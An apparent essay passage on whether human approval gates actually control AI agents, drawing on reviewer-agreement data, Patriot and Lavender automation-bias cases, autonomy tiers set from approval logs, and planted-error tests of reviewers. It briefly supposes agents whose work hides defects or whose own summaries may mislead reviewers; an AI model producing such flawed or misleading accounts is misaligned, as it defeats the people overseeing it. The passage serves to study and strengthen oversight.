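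Deciding which actions should require human approval is also difficult. Reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* rated the risk of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A fair test would run for several weeks with people who already do the work, such as accounts staff. Researchers would randomly assign them to approve either every action or only the critical ones. Within each group, half would see only the agent's summary, and half would also see a source that the agent cannot edit. Researchers would add the same mix of harmful actions to every group's work, and software would block any that got through.

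The main measure should be the share of all harmful actions that are stopped, with those that never reach a gate included in the total. Otherwise the group with fewer gates could look better just because nobody counted the harmful actions that bypassed them. If each harmful action were an independent test, about 100 per group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 14% from one of 30%. Researchers would need more in practice, because one inattentive person can miss several.

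If requiring fewer approvals stopped more harm, companies would have good reason to require approval only for critical functions. If the independent source helped more, they should improve the approval screen first. If no group stopped more than a small fraction of the harm, approval would be a poor basis for calling any function controlled.

### Military crews and machine-recommended targets

Air defence crews have had to judge a machine's recommendations under much greater pressure. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado and killed both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry criticised training that taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel,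 called for more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

The crew in this case decided to fire, so a record of who approved the launch would show a person in control. But an office reviewer usually has more than a minute to decide, and has no reason to fear being killed if she waits.

More recently, in April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target the software recommended. According to the report, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

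The Israel Defense Forces denied using AI to identify terrorists. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The two accounts differ mostly over how much checking people did. Data on review times and refusal rates would help settle this.

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes tools like Lavender, but its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists decision-support systems among its main concerns, partly because people may rely on them too much. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) argues for a binding legal duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Enforcing this duty would require a way to tell a meaningful review from a nominal one.

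### Classifying an agent by its approval log

Hsu and colleagues use the approval log to set an agent's autonomy tier. If people approve its requests reflexively, the agent moves from T2 to T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure.

Hsu and colleagues would check review times, edits and refusals, and whether the screen names the specific thing that will change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds warning signs, such as review times falling while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise.

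Most of these signs are ambiguous. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them, about as many as a careless one would. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Review time is also easy to fake. A clerk who knows her manager checks it can leave each invoice open for a minute.

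People who make a real effort to check an agent's work may still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

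Planted errors are better evidence because the company knows the right answer. It also needs enough of them. A reviewer who really catches 90% of errors has this chance of catching 29 in a row:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

To be about 95% confident that its reviewers catch more than 90% of errors, a company would therefore need them to catch all 29 of 29 planted errors. Hsu and colleagues' example profiles expire after a month. A team handling 80 approvals a day would see about 1,700 in that time, so the planted errors would make up less than 2% of its work, which seems reasonable for a critical function. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including false account numbers in supplier records as well as absurdly large payments.

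Changing the tier on the form isn't enough for a company whose reviewers fail this test, because T3 relies on a person who can take over when the agent asks, and reviewers who approve by reflex may do that badly too. Hsu and colleagues accept that a T4 agent, whose actions nobody approves in advance, can be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable person behind it, provided that software blocks out-of-bounds actions and the company has tested how the agent stops. For the invoice agent, that could mean lowering the daily limit and confirming the account number before each payment, whether or not the clerk stays.

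Few companies may be able to apply the test yet. Only 41 of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.
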